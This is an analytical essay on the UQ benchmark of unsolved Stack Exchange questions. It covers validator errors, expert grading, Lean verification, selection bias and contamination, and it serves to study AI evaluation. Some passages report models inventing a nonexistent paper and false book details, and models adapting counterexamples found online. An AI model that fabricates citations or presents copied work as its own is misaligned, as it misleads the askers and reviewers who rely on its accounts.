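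The reply also contains the false claim that nobody has constructed a countable field (a countable set closed under ordinary arithmetic) that gains no new numbers from this process. A routine construction starts with the rationals, repeatedly adds all the solutions and everything that arithmetic can make from them, and combines the resulting sets. Any equation uses only finitely many numbers, which all appear by some step, so the next step includes its solutions. The validator missed this error, and the asker's published comments don't mention it.

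DPLL is a standard search method for deciding whether a logical formula can be true. A user of Theoretical Computer Science asked whether a randomised version is always fast on formulas whose clauses overlap so little that a solution must exist. o3's answer was that nobody knows, with an explanation of why there was neither a proof nor a counterexample. The validator accepted this answer, even though its prompt includes an instruction to reject answers of this kind. A human reviewer rejected it for not stating whether the conjecture is true. By the same standard, o3-pro's answer about the chain of sets should also have failed.

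A MathOverflow user asked whether a "known/canonical" topos (a kind of mathematical universe) corresponds to a technique called forcing as used in computability theory, and said references would be welcome. o3-pro described a construction and cited several works. The reviewer found that one cited paper did not exist, and marked the reply incorrect without assessing the mathematics. A false reference is a serious fault when the question is partly about what is known, but it doesn't show whether the construction works. The reply also made a mathematical error by assuming that subobjects of the natural numbers in this topos correspond to the sets a program can list, when in fact there is one for every set of natural numbers.

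A user of Science Fiction & Fantasy asked about a story in which a man wakes from suspended animation to find that society has collapsed. o3-pro's answer was Wilson Tucker's 1970 novel *The Year of the Quiet Sun*, with the caveat that its hero travels through time instead. The asker thought this was probably the book, but another user pointed out that the reply contained invented details about the book's length and publication. Someone later posted the same title on Stack Exchange, citing the model's answer, and the asker accepted it. UQ marks the model's reply as incorrect, even though it identified the story.

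Two of UQ's 10 solved questions are borderline. A reviewer who reads the posts strictly might remove both, while a more lenient one might add the novel.

A single verdict also hides which parts of a reply are good, so reviewers could record separately whether it answers the question as worded, whether its main claim is right, and whether its references exist and support that claim. The novel would then pass on the main claim and fail on supporting details. The "nobody knows" reply would fail the first test even if the problem is open. Writing down what would count as an answer before seeing any replies, as recommended earlier, would also have exposed the problem with "directly".

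### Getting answers back to the askers

The asker is often the best person to settle such disputes, and posting a model's reply on the original site would be an obvious way to reach them. Many of the sites forbid it. In 2025 Stack Exchange had no ban covering the whole network, and Nie and colleagues list the rules that individual sites had set:

- Mathematics, Science Fiction & Fantasy and Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content.
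- MathOverflow warned that it would probably delete posts whose mathematics appeared to be AI-generated, and might suspend people who kept posting them.
- Cross Validated (a statistics site), Cryptography, History, Physics, Puzzling and Theoretical Computer Science allowed AI-generated content if users credited it properly.

The four sites with bans or deletion rules supply at least 361 of UQ's 500 questions. Because of these rules, the reply about *The Year of the Quiet Sun* soon disappeared after Nie's team posted it on Science Fiction & Fantasy. The asker accepted the title only after a person had posted it.

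For most questions, then, Nie and colleagues have to contact askers privately or persuade them to visit UQ's own site, where anyone can review a reply and say how confident they are. They expect the site's early users to be mostly AI researchers and hobbyists, although many of the questions need specialists.

#### The public leaderboard

Checking has progressed slowly. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, as saved in June 2026, lists nine models, all released in 2025. It also lists 10 questions solved by models, the same number as in September 2025.

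The site ranks models by verified solutions. GPT-5 had the most replies accepted by the validator, on 88 of the 500 questions (17.6%), but ranked sixth because nobody had verified any of them. UQ's separate page for GPT-5, stored in May 2026, also lists no solved questions. DeepSeek-R1 ranked fifth with 11 accepted replies, one of them verified.

GPT-5's zero doesn't mean that its answers are wrong. If nobody has checked its 88 accepted answers, anywhere from 0 to 88 of them could be right. In the September data, o3-pro had 75 accepted answers, of which 46 had been checked and 4 were right, so the range is 4 to 33. A leaderboard that showed how many answers were accepted, checked and right would let readers distinguish a model whose answers were wrong from one whose answers hadn't been checked.

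### Proofs that a computer can check

Some mathematical questions don't need a validator, because a model can submit its proof in Lean for a computer to check. Adamczewski's OEIS Open and the Erdős benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom both work this way.

*TCSExam*, a test from Moonshot AI, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, includes 30 open conjectures from theoretical computer science. According to DoNews' *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026), an AI assistant translated each problem into Lean. A second assistant compared the translation with the original paper, tried special cases and translated it back into ordinary language. Each conjecture has one blank for a proof and one for a disproof, and a model has to fill one of them.

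Lean checks only the statement it receives. If the translator leaves out a condition, a model may prove something easier than the original conjecture, and Lean will still accept the proof.

Lean also doesn't check where a proof came from. Only six attempts at the 30 conjectures passed, and they covered just two conjectures. The models had web access for this part of the test, and OpenAI had already published counterexamples to both conjectures with Lean proofs. The two successful models found these proofs online and adapted them. All six proofs were valid, but none showed that a model could solve an open problem by itself.

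All-or-nothing marking misses some progress. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on the conjectures, although it proved a new case of one of them, the Alon–Jaeger–Tarsi conjecture. Earlier work had reached size 8 over the field with five elements, and Astra reached size 9 with a proof that Lean verified. A separate list of verified partial results would record such advances without counting them as full solutions.

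The five disputed questions show how much of UQ could be checked with Lean. The question about the chain of sets suits Lean well because a model would have to prove that the chain grows forever or that it stops, and a report that the problem is open would fail automatically. The DPLL question would also work once someone had defined the algorithm and its expected running time precisely.

Lean could confirm the value of the integral, but it would also accept a proof that uses the differential geometry the asker wanted to avoid. It could verify that a proposed topos has a certain property, but not that specialists consider the topos canonical. It could not check an answer to the question about the science-fiction novel.

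### Keeping the answers hidden for a while

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the certainty of an answer key by using questions that are solved but whose answers are unpublished. The mathematicians running the project collected 10 questions from their own research, each with a proof of about five pages or less. They put encrypted answers online, published the questions, and released the answers about a week later, on 13 February 2026.

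The hidden proofs show that the questions have answers, and keeping them off the internet prevents models from copying them. But they can't be used to mark answers automatically, because a correct proof may look nothing like the hidden one. Abouzaid and colleagues set no formal grading scheme for this first batch, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check.

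The second batch was more rigorous. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions. At least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. The organisers then used the referees' reports to give each solution one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two grades counted as a pass, and seven of the 10 problems had at least one passing solution.

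Expert marking still left some doubt. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best system's score as "six or seven" because some solutions were on the border of minor revisions. Referees also noticed that solutions often explained routine steps in detail but rushed through the hardest ones, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed results. UQ's validator doesn't search the web, so it is poorly equipped to catch bad citations.

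First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution in the October 2026 batch. That batch also introduced a penalty for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no solution. UQ has no such penalty, so o3-pro lost no points for its 42 confirmed wrong answers.

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines several companies' models, solved nine of the 10 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Together, the systems tested solved all 10. Only four of Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations. If reviewers had given each solution a single verdict covering both correctness and citations, they would have had to either overlook poor citations or fail some correct proofs.

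| | Lean | First Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Open or solved | Solved but unpublished |
| Who marks the answers | A program | At least two specialists |
| Main remaining doubt | Whether the formal statement matches the question | Borderline gaps in a proof |
| Protection against copying | None, unless testers block the web and account for training data | Secrecy until the test is over |
| Main cost | Writing formal statements and proofs | Expert time and a new set of questions each round |

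Neither method could replace UQ's reviewers entirely. First Proof's questions already have answers, so solving one usually adds less to knowledge than solving an open question. Expert marking also takes a lot of time. In the second batch, 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, about one and a half expert-days each. At that rate, marking the 193 UQ replies that the validator accepted would take nearly 300 expert-days.

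First Proof could help measure the accuracy of UQ's validator. The project publishes AI solutions together with the referees' reports on them. Running the validator on these solutions, without web access and with a model trained before their release, would show how often it accepts correct and incorrect research-level proofs. Those rates would be a better guide to how the validator performs on UQ's mathematics questions than results from an exam with short answers and an answer key that contains errors.

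## How the source and the filters bias the test

Even if referees marked every reply correctly, a UQ score would only measure a model's success on 500 particular questions. It is evidence about unsolved questions in general only if those 500 resemble the rest. They differ partly because of who uses Stack Exchange and partly because of which questions Nie and colleagues kept at each filtering stage.

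### Who asks and who votes

Most of the data on the network's users comes from Stack Overflow. More than 49,000 people from 177 countries responded to its *2025 Developer Survey* (2025). Ten countries supplied about 60% of the responses, and all of them except India are in Europe or North America. The United States supplied 20.4%. The most common jobs were full-stack developer (27%) and back-end developer (14%), and 11% of respondents were students. Respondents choose to take part, so they may not be typical of developers worldwide, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

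Some evidence suggests that the survey misses part of the community. Bachschi, Hannák and colleagues (2020), in *From Asking to Answering*, were able to work out the locations of 47% of users from their profiles. India had 17.8% of these users but only 10.2% of the respondents to the 2019 survey, while the United States had 22% and 23.6%. Stack Overflow's main site accepts only English, which Bachschi and colleagues list as one reason its users are concentrated in North America and Western Europe.

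Women are a small minority on Stack Overflow, though estimates vary. They made up 5.3% of respondents to the 2021 survey, according to *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (2024). In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) inferred gender from names and countries and estimated that women were about 11% of those who had posted answers. Their software was right about 80% of the time when it labelled someone a woman.

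Votes come from an even narrower group than questions do. Amendola and colleagues summarise earlier research in which women were more likely to ask questions, and men were more likely to answer and vote. In that research, users also tended to upvote posts by people with high reputations regardless of quality. If they treat questions the same way, requiring a minimum number of votes partly selects for questions from high-reputation users.

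These figures may not represent UQ well, because Stack Overflow supplies only 21 of its 500 questions. For the mathematics sites, the closest comparison is people who post research papers online. *Women's Representation in Mathematics Subfields* (2015) found that women were 17% of the mathematics authors whose gender was known. The users of Mathematics and MathOverflow may differ from that group, since many are students or amateurs.

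A site's membership affects which subjects come up and which questions go unanswered, even though the asker's country or gender doesn't change whether a proof is correct. The person looking for the comic about Europa had read it around 1990 in a Norwegian magazine that few users of an English-language site would have seen. A forum for Norwegian comic collectors might have named the story within a day. The long wait for an answer was therefore evidence about the site's readers as well as about the question.

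UQ has almost no questions in languages other than English. The 80 sites included Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Russian versions of Stack Overflow, but only the Japanese and Russian versions have questions in the final set. They apparently supplied three in total, since 18 of the 21 Stack Overflow questions came from the main site.

#### The advantage of old posts

Older posts have had more time to collect votes, and Nie and colleagues list no correction for a post's age. Suppose a MathOverflow post from 2011 gains four votes a year and one from 2021 gains six. By 2025, the older post has 56 votes and the newer one has 24, so a ranking by total votes puts the older post first even though it gains votes more slowly.

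Dividing each total by the post's age would probably overcorrect, because a post is most visible when it is new. Comparing posts within each site and year, as suggested earlier, is safer.

### What the question judge kept

Stack Exchange groups its sites into five broad categories. The table below shows how many posts in each category reached UQ's question judge and how many passed. The last two columns compare the final set with a random draw of 500 from the posts that passed.

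| Category | Posts judged | Posts passed | Pass rate | Expected in a random 500 | In UQ's 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 8,994 | 152 | 1.7% | 10 | 52 |
| Science | 21,344 | 6,167 | 28.9% | 401 | 395 |
| Life & Arts | 2,922 | 1,330 | 45.5% | 87 | 35 |
| Culture & Recreation | 394 | 27 | 6.9% | 2 | 16 |
| Business | 245 | 8 | 3.3% | 1 | 2 |

A Life & Arts post was about 27 times as likely to pass as a Technology post. Only 152 Technology posts passed, whereas about 2,040 would have passed at the overall rate of 22.7%.

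One possible explanation is the requirement for an objective answer. A proof is either valid or not, and a request to identify a story has one correct title. Many programming questions have several acceptable answers, and choosing among them is partly a matter of taste. MathOverflow's house rules also encourage the kind of question that the judge is more likely to accept. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* describes how these rules stress precision and a clear answer.

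The two limits on difficulty could also remove more programming questions than story-identification questions. The judge rejects a post if it rates the question as one experts would probably solve, and it may rate almost any bug as fixable by a good programmer. It also rejects posts that GPT-4o seems to have answered. Because the judge can't run code, it may accept a plausible program that doesn't work, but it may catch a wrong guess at a story's title if the guess conflicts with details in the post.

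The clarity requirement may be a third source of bias. A fault in a program can depend on the software version, the hardware or a file that the asker never posted, so the judge may reject the post for missing information.

The published counts show that the judge treated the categories very differently, but they don't show which of these explanations is right, because Nie and colleagues don't report how often each category failed each criterion. The reason matters for interpreting the test. If most Technology posts failed on objectivity, UQ leaves out questions that nobody could have marked consistently, whereas if they failed on difficulty, it leaves out questions that one model rated as easy, perhaps wrongly.

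The categories are also crude. Cryptography and Quantum Computing count as Technology, although many of their questions are close to mathematics. The paper lists Puzzling under Life & Arts in its main text but under Culture & Recreation in its table of the final set, so the counts for those two categories may be inconsistent between stages.

A builder could estimate how many good Technology posts the judge rejected by asking programmers to assess a random 100 of the 8,842 rejects on each criterion separately. If they considered 10 of them good, the judge would have rejected about 880 good posts, almost six times as many Technology posts as it passed altogether.

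The same calculation is impossible for the rules on age, views and votes, because the paper has no category breakdown of the original 3 million posts. Those rules may have changed the mix even more than the judge did.

### How the final selection changed the mix

The last stage partly reversed the judge's effect. Technology rose from 2% of the posts that passed the judge to 10% of the final set, and Life & Arts fell from 17% to 7%.

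Much of this shift came from how many questions Nie and colleagues took from each site, which they don't explain. If they had taken the top 100 from MathOverflow instead of 200, and the top 135 from Science Fiction & Fantasy instead of 35, Science would have made up 59% of UQ instead of 79%, and Life & Arts 27% instead of 7%. The selection method would have been the same, but models that are good at identifying stories would have scored much better.

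Three sites (MathOverflow, Mathematics, and Theoretical Computer Science) supply 70% of the questions (349 of 500) and 88% of the diamond subset (22 of 25). The sites with no questions in the final set include Law, Astronomy, Electrical Engineering, and Movies & TV.

A UQ score therefore mainly measures performance in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are concentrated in science and technology, and attribute this to both their own filters and Stack Exchange's users. They don't claim that UQ represents unsolved questions in general.

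### What a model may have seen in training

Every question in UQ was at least two years old when Nie and colleagues collected it, and anyone could read or download it along with its comments. The safest assumption is that most of the tested models saw many of these posts in training. Bean and colleagues advise builders to check whether a benchmark's source material appears in common training data, and Stack Exchange material almost certainly does.

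An open question has no answer to memorise, so a correct proof is an achievement even if the model has seen the question many times.

Exposure can still help in other ways. Comments may contain partial results, useful references or warnings about approaches that fail. A model may also remember a copy of the question that somebody answered on another site.

Exposure could also hurt a model's performance. A model trained on many statements that a problem is open may repeat them instead of attempting a solution, as several models did with the two-coloured plane problem.

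#### A known theorem in the wrong place

Even if a post has no answer, the literature may contain a closely related result. A user of Cross Validated, the statistics site, asked about an *N* × *k* matrix *M* of independent standard normal numbers. Multiplying *M* by a diagonal matrix *D* scales each row by a fixed amount. The QR decomposition then writes the result as

*DM* = *QR*,

where the columns of *Q* are perpendicular and have length 1, and *R* has only zeros below its diagonal. The asker wanted to know the probability distribution of *Q*.

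DeepSeek-R1 replied that *Q* follows the "matrix angular central Gaussian" distribution, whose density is proportional to

|*Q*ᵀ*D*⁻²*Q*|^(−*N*/2).

The solution to one of UQ's 10 solved questions cited a 1987 paper and a 2003 textbook. The asker told Nie and colleagues that it looked correct on a first reading, and a mathematics PhD student who co-wrote the UQ paper also approved it.

The formula is right when *M* has one column, a case statisticians had already described. With two or more columns, it is wrong unless all the scaling factors have the same size. The formula gives the distribution for the polar decomposition, which treats all the columns alike, so swapping two columns of *Q* leaves the density unchanged. The QR decomposition instead builds the first column of *Q* from the first column of *DM* alone, and the second from the part of the second column of *DM* that is orthogonal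 to the first. If *D* scales the first row far more than the others, the first column of *Q* points almost entirely along the first axis and the second column hardly at all.

Training on published work in statistics thus probably gave the model a real theorem close to the one it needed. This theorem was enough to answer the simplest case and to convince two readers of the model's answer to the general case.

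#### Exposure after release

UQ's own release creates a more direct problem, because the paper includes complete model answers with the reviewers' verdicts, and the public site has many more. A model trained on this material could repeat an approved answer, including a wrong one like DeepSeek-R1's. Scores for newer models therefore need the training-cutoff rules described earlier.

A tester can check whether a model has memorized a post by supplying the title and first half of the body and asking for the rest. A long word-for-word match shows that the post was in the training data. The tester can then ask what the commenters suggested. If the model does better on questions whose comments it can reproduce, the comments may have helped, but those questions may also be better known or easier.

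### Conjectures drawn at random

Builders could reduce selection bias by choosing open questions at random, but few benchmarks of any kind use random sampling. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used some random sampling and 7.0% relied on it entirely.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew mathematical conjectures at random to get a fuller picture of what models can do than a list of famous successes provides. They started with 3,738 conjectures from OpenConjecture, a collection taken from recent mathematics preprints, and used two rounds of language-model screening to remove those that didn't seem to be open. They also removed 769 from papers whose main subject wasn't listed as mathematics, which left 1,924.

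They then picked 200 papers at random and one conjecture at random from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 first, with the full paper and web search. A stronger model tried the unresolved ones, without web search but with the earlier attempt to build on, and a third model tried those that were still unresolved.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share given an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
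| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% |
| All | | 200 | 70 | 55 | 62.5% |

The median cost of an attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the pass.

Because the sample of 200 conjectures is random, it can be used to estimate the result for the whole filtered collection. If the same models worked in the same way on one conjecture from every paper in the collection, they would probably propose an answer for between 56% and 69% of them. No similar calculation is possible for o3-pro's 15% pass rate on UQ, because UQ's 500 questions are not a random sample of any larger group.

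After a model proposed an answer to a conjecture, a fresh copy of the same model reviewed it, and 84% of the answers passed. Jenne and colleagues did not ask experts to verify the answers, and they warn against treating the figures as rates of newly solved problems. Their caution is justified, because few of the answers that UQ's validator accepted passed human checking.

#### Representative but uneven

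Random sampling also brings in weak questions. A model reviewer classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely try them. Some worked because the conjecture left out an assumption. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another gave a graph with a single point as a counterexample. The people who posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases.

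Nine of the proofs were of conjectures that a later preprint had already settled, even though the researchers had screened for this twice. In three of the nine, the model also gave an argument of its own.

UQ's rules on age, views and votes are meant to remove questions like these. A builder who uses such rules gets harder questions but can no longer say what larger group they represent. Before Jenne and colleagues tested models on the conjectures, a model had rated how likely each one was to be solved soon. The average rating was 0.34 for conjectures the models went on to prove and 0.26 for those they left unresolved. The ratings of the two groups overlapped a great deal, but a builder who picked only highly rated conjectures would probably have reported a higher success rate.

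A random sample also has the limits of its source. These conjectures come from a few months of mathematics preprints, so the results don't extend to history or programming. Taking one conjecture per paper stops a few papers from dominating the sample, but it gives less weight to each conjecture in a paper that contains many, so the success rate across all conjectures could be different.

### Whether human questions measure AI ability

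Even a representative sample of human questions might be a poor test of a model. Nie and colleagues cite Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) and Sühr and colleagues (2025), who caution against evaluating AI with problems made for people.

The concern is *construct validity*, which Bean and colleagues define as how far a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. A person who answers a hard question on MathOverflow can probably also do easier mathematics, because people usually learn that first. A model might answer the same question by recalling an obscure lemma, yet fail at a simpler task that any mathematician could do. Its UQ score would then be a poor guide to its mathematical ability, and a worse one to its general reasoning.

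Nie and colleagues reply that people posted these questions because they wanted answers, so solving them is useful whatever it reveals about the model. They treat progress on UQ as a separate goal that complements measuring ability.

This reply is convincing for individual questions, since a correct proof is useful to the person who needed it, whatever else the model can do. It is less convincing as a defence of the score, because the number of questions solved doesn't measure usefulness either. Identifying a comic that someone half remembers and solving a problem that 50 mathematicians upvoted each add one to the score. Some answers may also have lost their value, since a programmer who asked about a bug in 2014 has probably replaced the software.

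UQ's site also ranks models by how many questions they have solved, and readers will naturally take the ranking as a measure of ability. To support this, a builder would have to show that a model's results on UQ predict how well it does elsewhere. For example, the models that solve the most Stack Overflow questions in UQ should also do well on new programming problems from working developers. This is plausible because scores on other benchmarks correlate strongly with one another, but too few questions in the final set have been solved to test it.

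### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to report scores by site. Of UQ's 10 solved questions, six came from "math", apparently the Mathematics site, and one each from Physics, Stack Overflow, Cross Validated and Retrocomputing. If that reading is right, models had solved 6 of the 108 questions from Mathematics and none of the 200 from MathOverflow. That difference is not visible in the overall score of 10 out of 500. It may be partly due to which answers reviewers had managed to check.

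A separate score for each site is useful only if the site has enough questions. Twelve of UQ's 35 sites have one question each, so a model can score only 0% or 100% on each. Only five have more than 20 questions, so a builder could report those five separately and combine the rest by subject.

#### Reweighting the score

A builder can also recalculate an overall score as if the test had a different mix of subjects. The formula is

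reweighted score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …,

where *p* is the model's success rate in a subject and *w* is the share that the subject ought to have. The shares must add up to 1.

Suppose two models have been tested on UQ and reviewers have checked every answer. The results below are invented, but the number of questions in each group is real. The target shares are each group's share of the 33,916 posts that passed the rules.

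| Subject | Questions in UQ | Target share | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 395 | 63.0% | 40 (10.1%) | 24 (6.1%) |
| Technology | 52 | 26.5% | 2 (3.8%) | 10 (19.2%) |
| Other | 53 | 10.5% | 2 (3.8%) | 5 (9.4%) |
| **Ordinary score** | 500 | | **8.8%** | **7.8%** |
| **Reweighted score** | | 100% | **7.8%** | **9.9%** |

Model A leads on the ordinary score because most of the questions are in its best subject, but Model B leads after reweighting. Neither ranking is more correct until the builder states which mix of questions the test should represent.

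Reweighting makes the result less precise, because the 52 Technology questions now determine more than a quarter of the score. Model B's true success rate on such questions could be from about 11% to 32%. The reweighted test is about as precise as an evenly weighted one with 390 questions.

Reweighting also can't undo selection within a subject. The judge passed only 1.7% of Technology posts, and the 52 in UQ came from those. Giving the 52 more weight corrects the subject mix but doesn't make them typical of the thousands the judge rejected.

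#### Setting quotas early

Quotas fix the number of questions from each subject in advance, which avoids heavy weights, but they are hard to impose after the filters have run. To match the target shares above, UQ would need about 133 Technology questions, or seven in eight of those that passed the judge. Equal quotas of 100 per category would be impossible because only 27 Culture & Recreation posts and eight Business posts passed.

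A builder should therefore set a quota for each subject before filtering and calibrate the judge separately for each one. If too few posts pass in one subject, experts can check whether the judge rejected any good questions. If they find none, leaving the quota unfilled and reporting the shortfall is better than lowering the standard.

#### Publishing the rejected posts

Outsiders can check these choices only if they can see which posts the builder left out. A useful release would list all 33,916 posts that reached the question judge, with each post's site, date and votes, the judge's verdict on every criterion, and the stage at which the post was removed. Other researchers could then apply different quotas or find out why so few Technology posts passed.

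The posts are already public, so listing them would reveal little that models couldn't have seen, but it would identify the likely replacements for solved questions. A builder who wants to withhold some of those replacements could leave a random tenth of the reserve off the list and publish that tenth later.

Researchers could also use the list to test how choosing questions by votes affects the results. Nie and colleagues left out 7,185 posts that had passed the judge. A researcher could draw 100 of these at random, matching each site's share of UQ where enough posts remain, and run the same models and validator on them. If o3-pro's answers passed on 30 of the 100, compared with 15% of UQ's questions, the true pass rate for the unselected posts would probably be between 22% and 40%. That would suggest that the popular questions are harder, or that the validator passes wrong answers to the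 less popular ones more often. Specialists could help settle which by grading the answers that passed in both groups.
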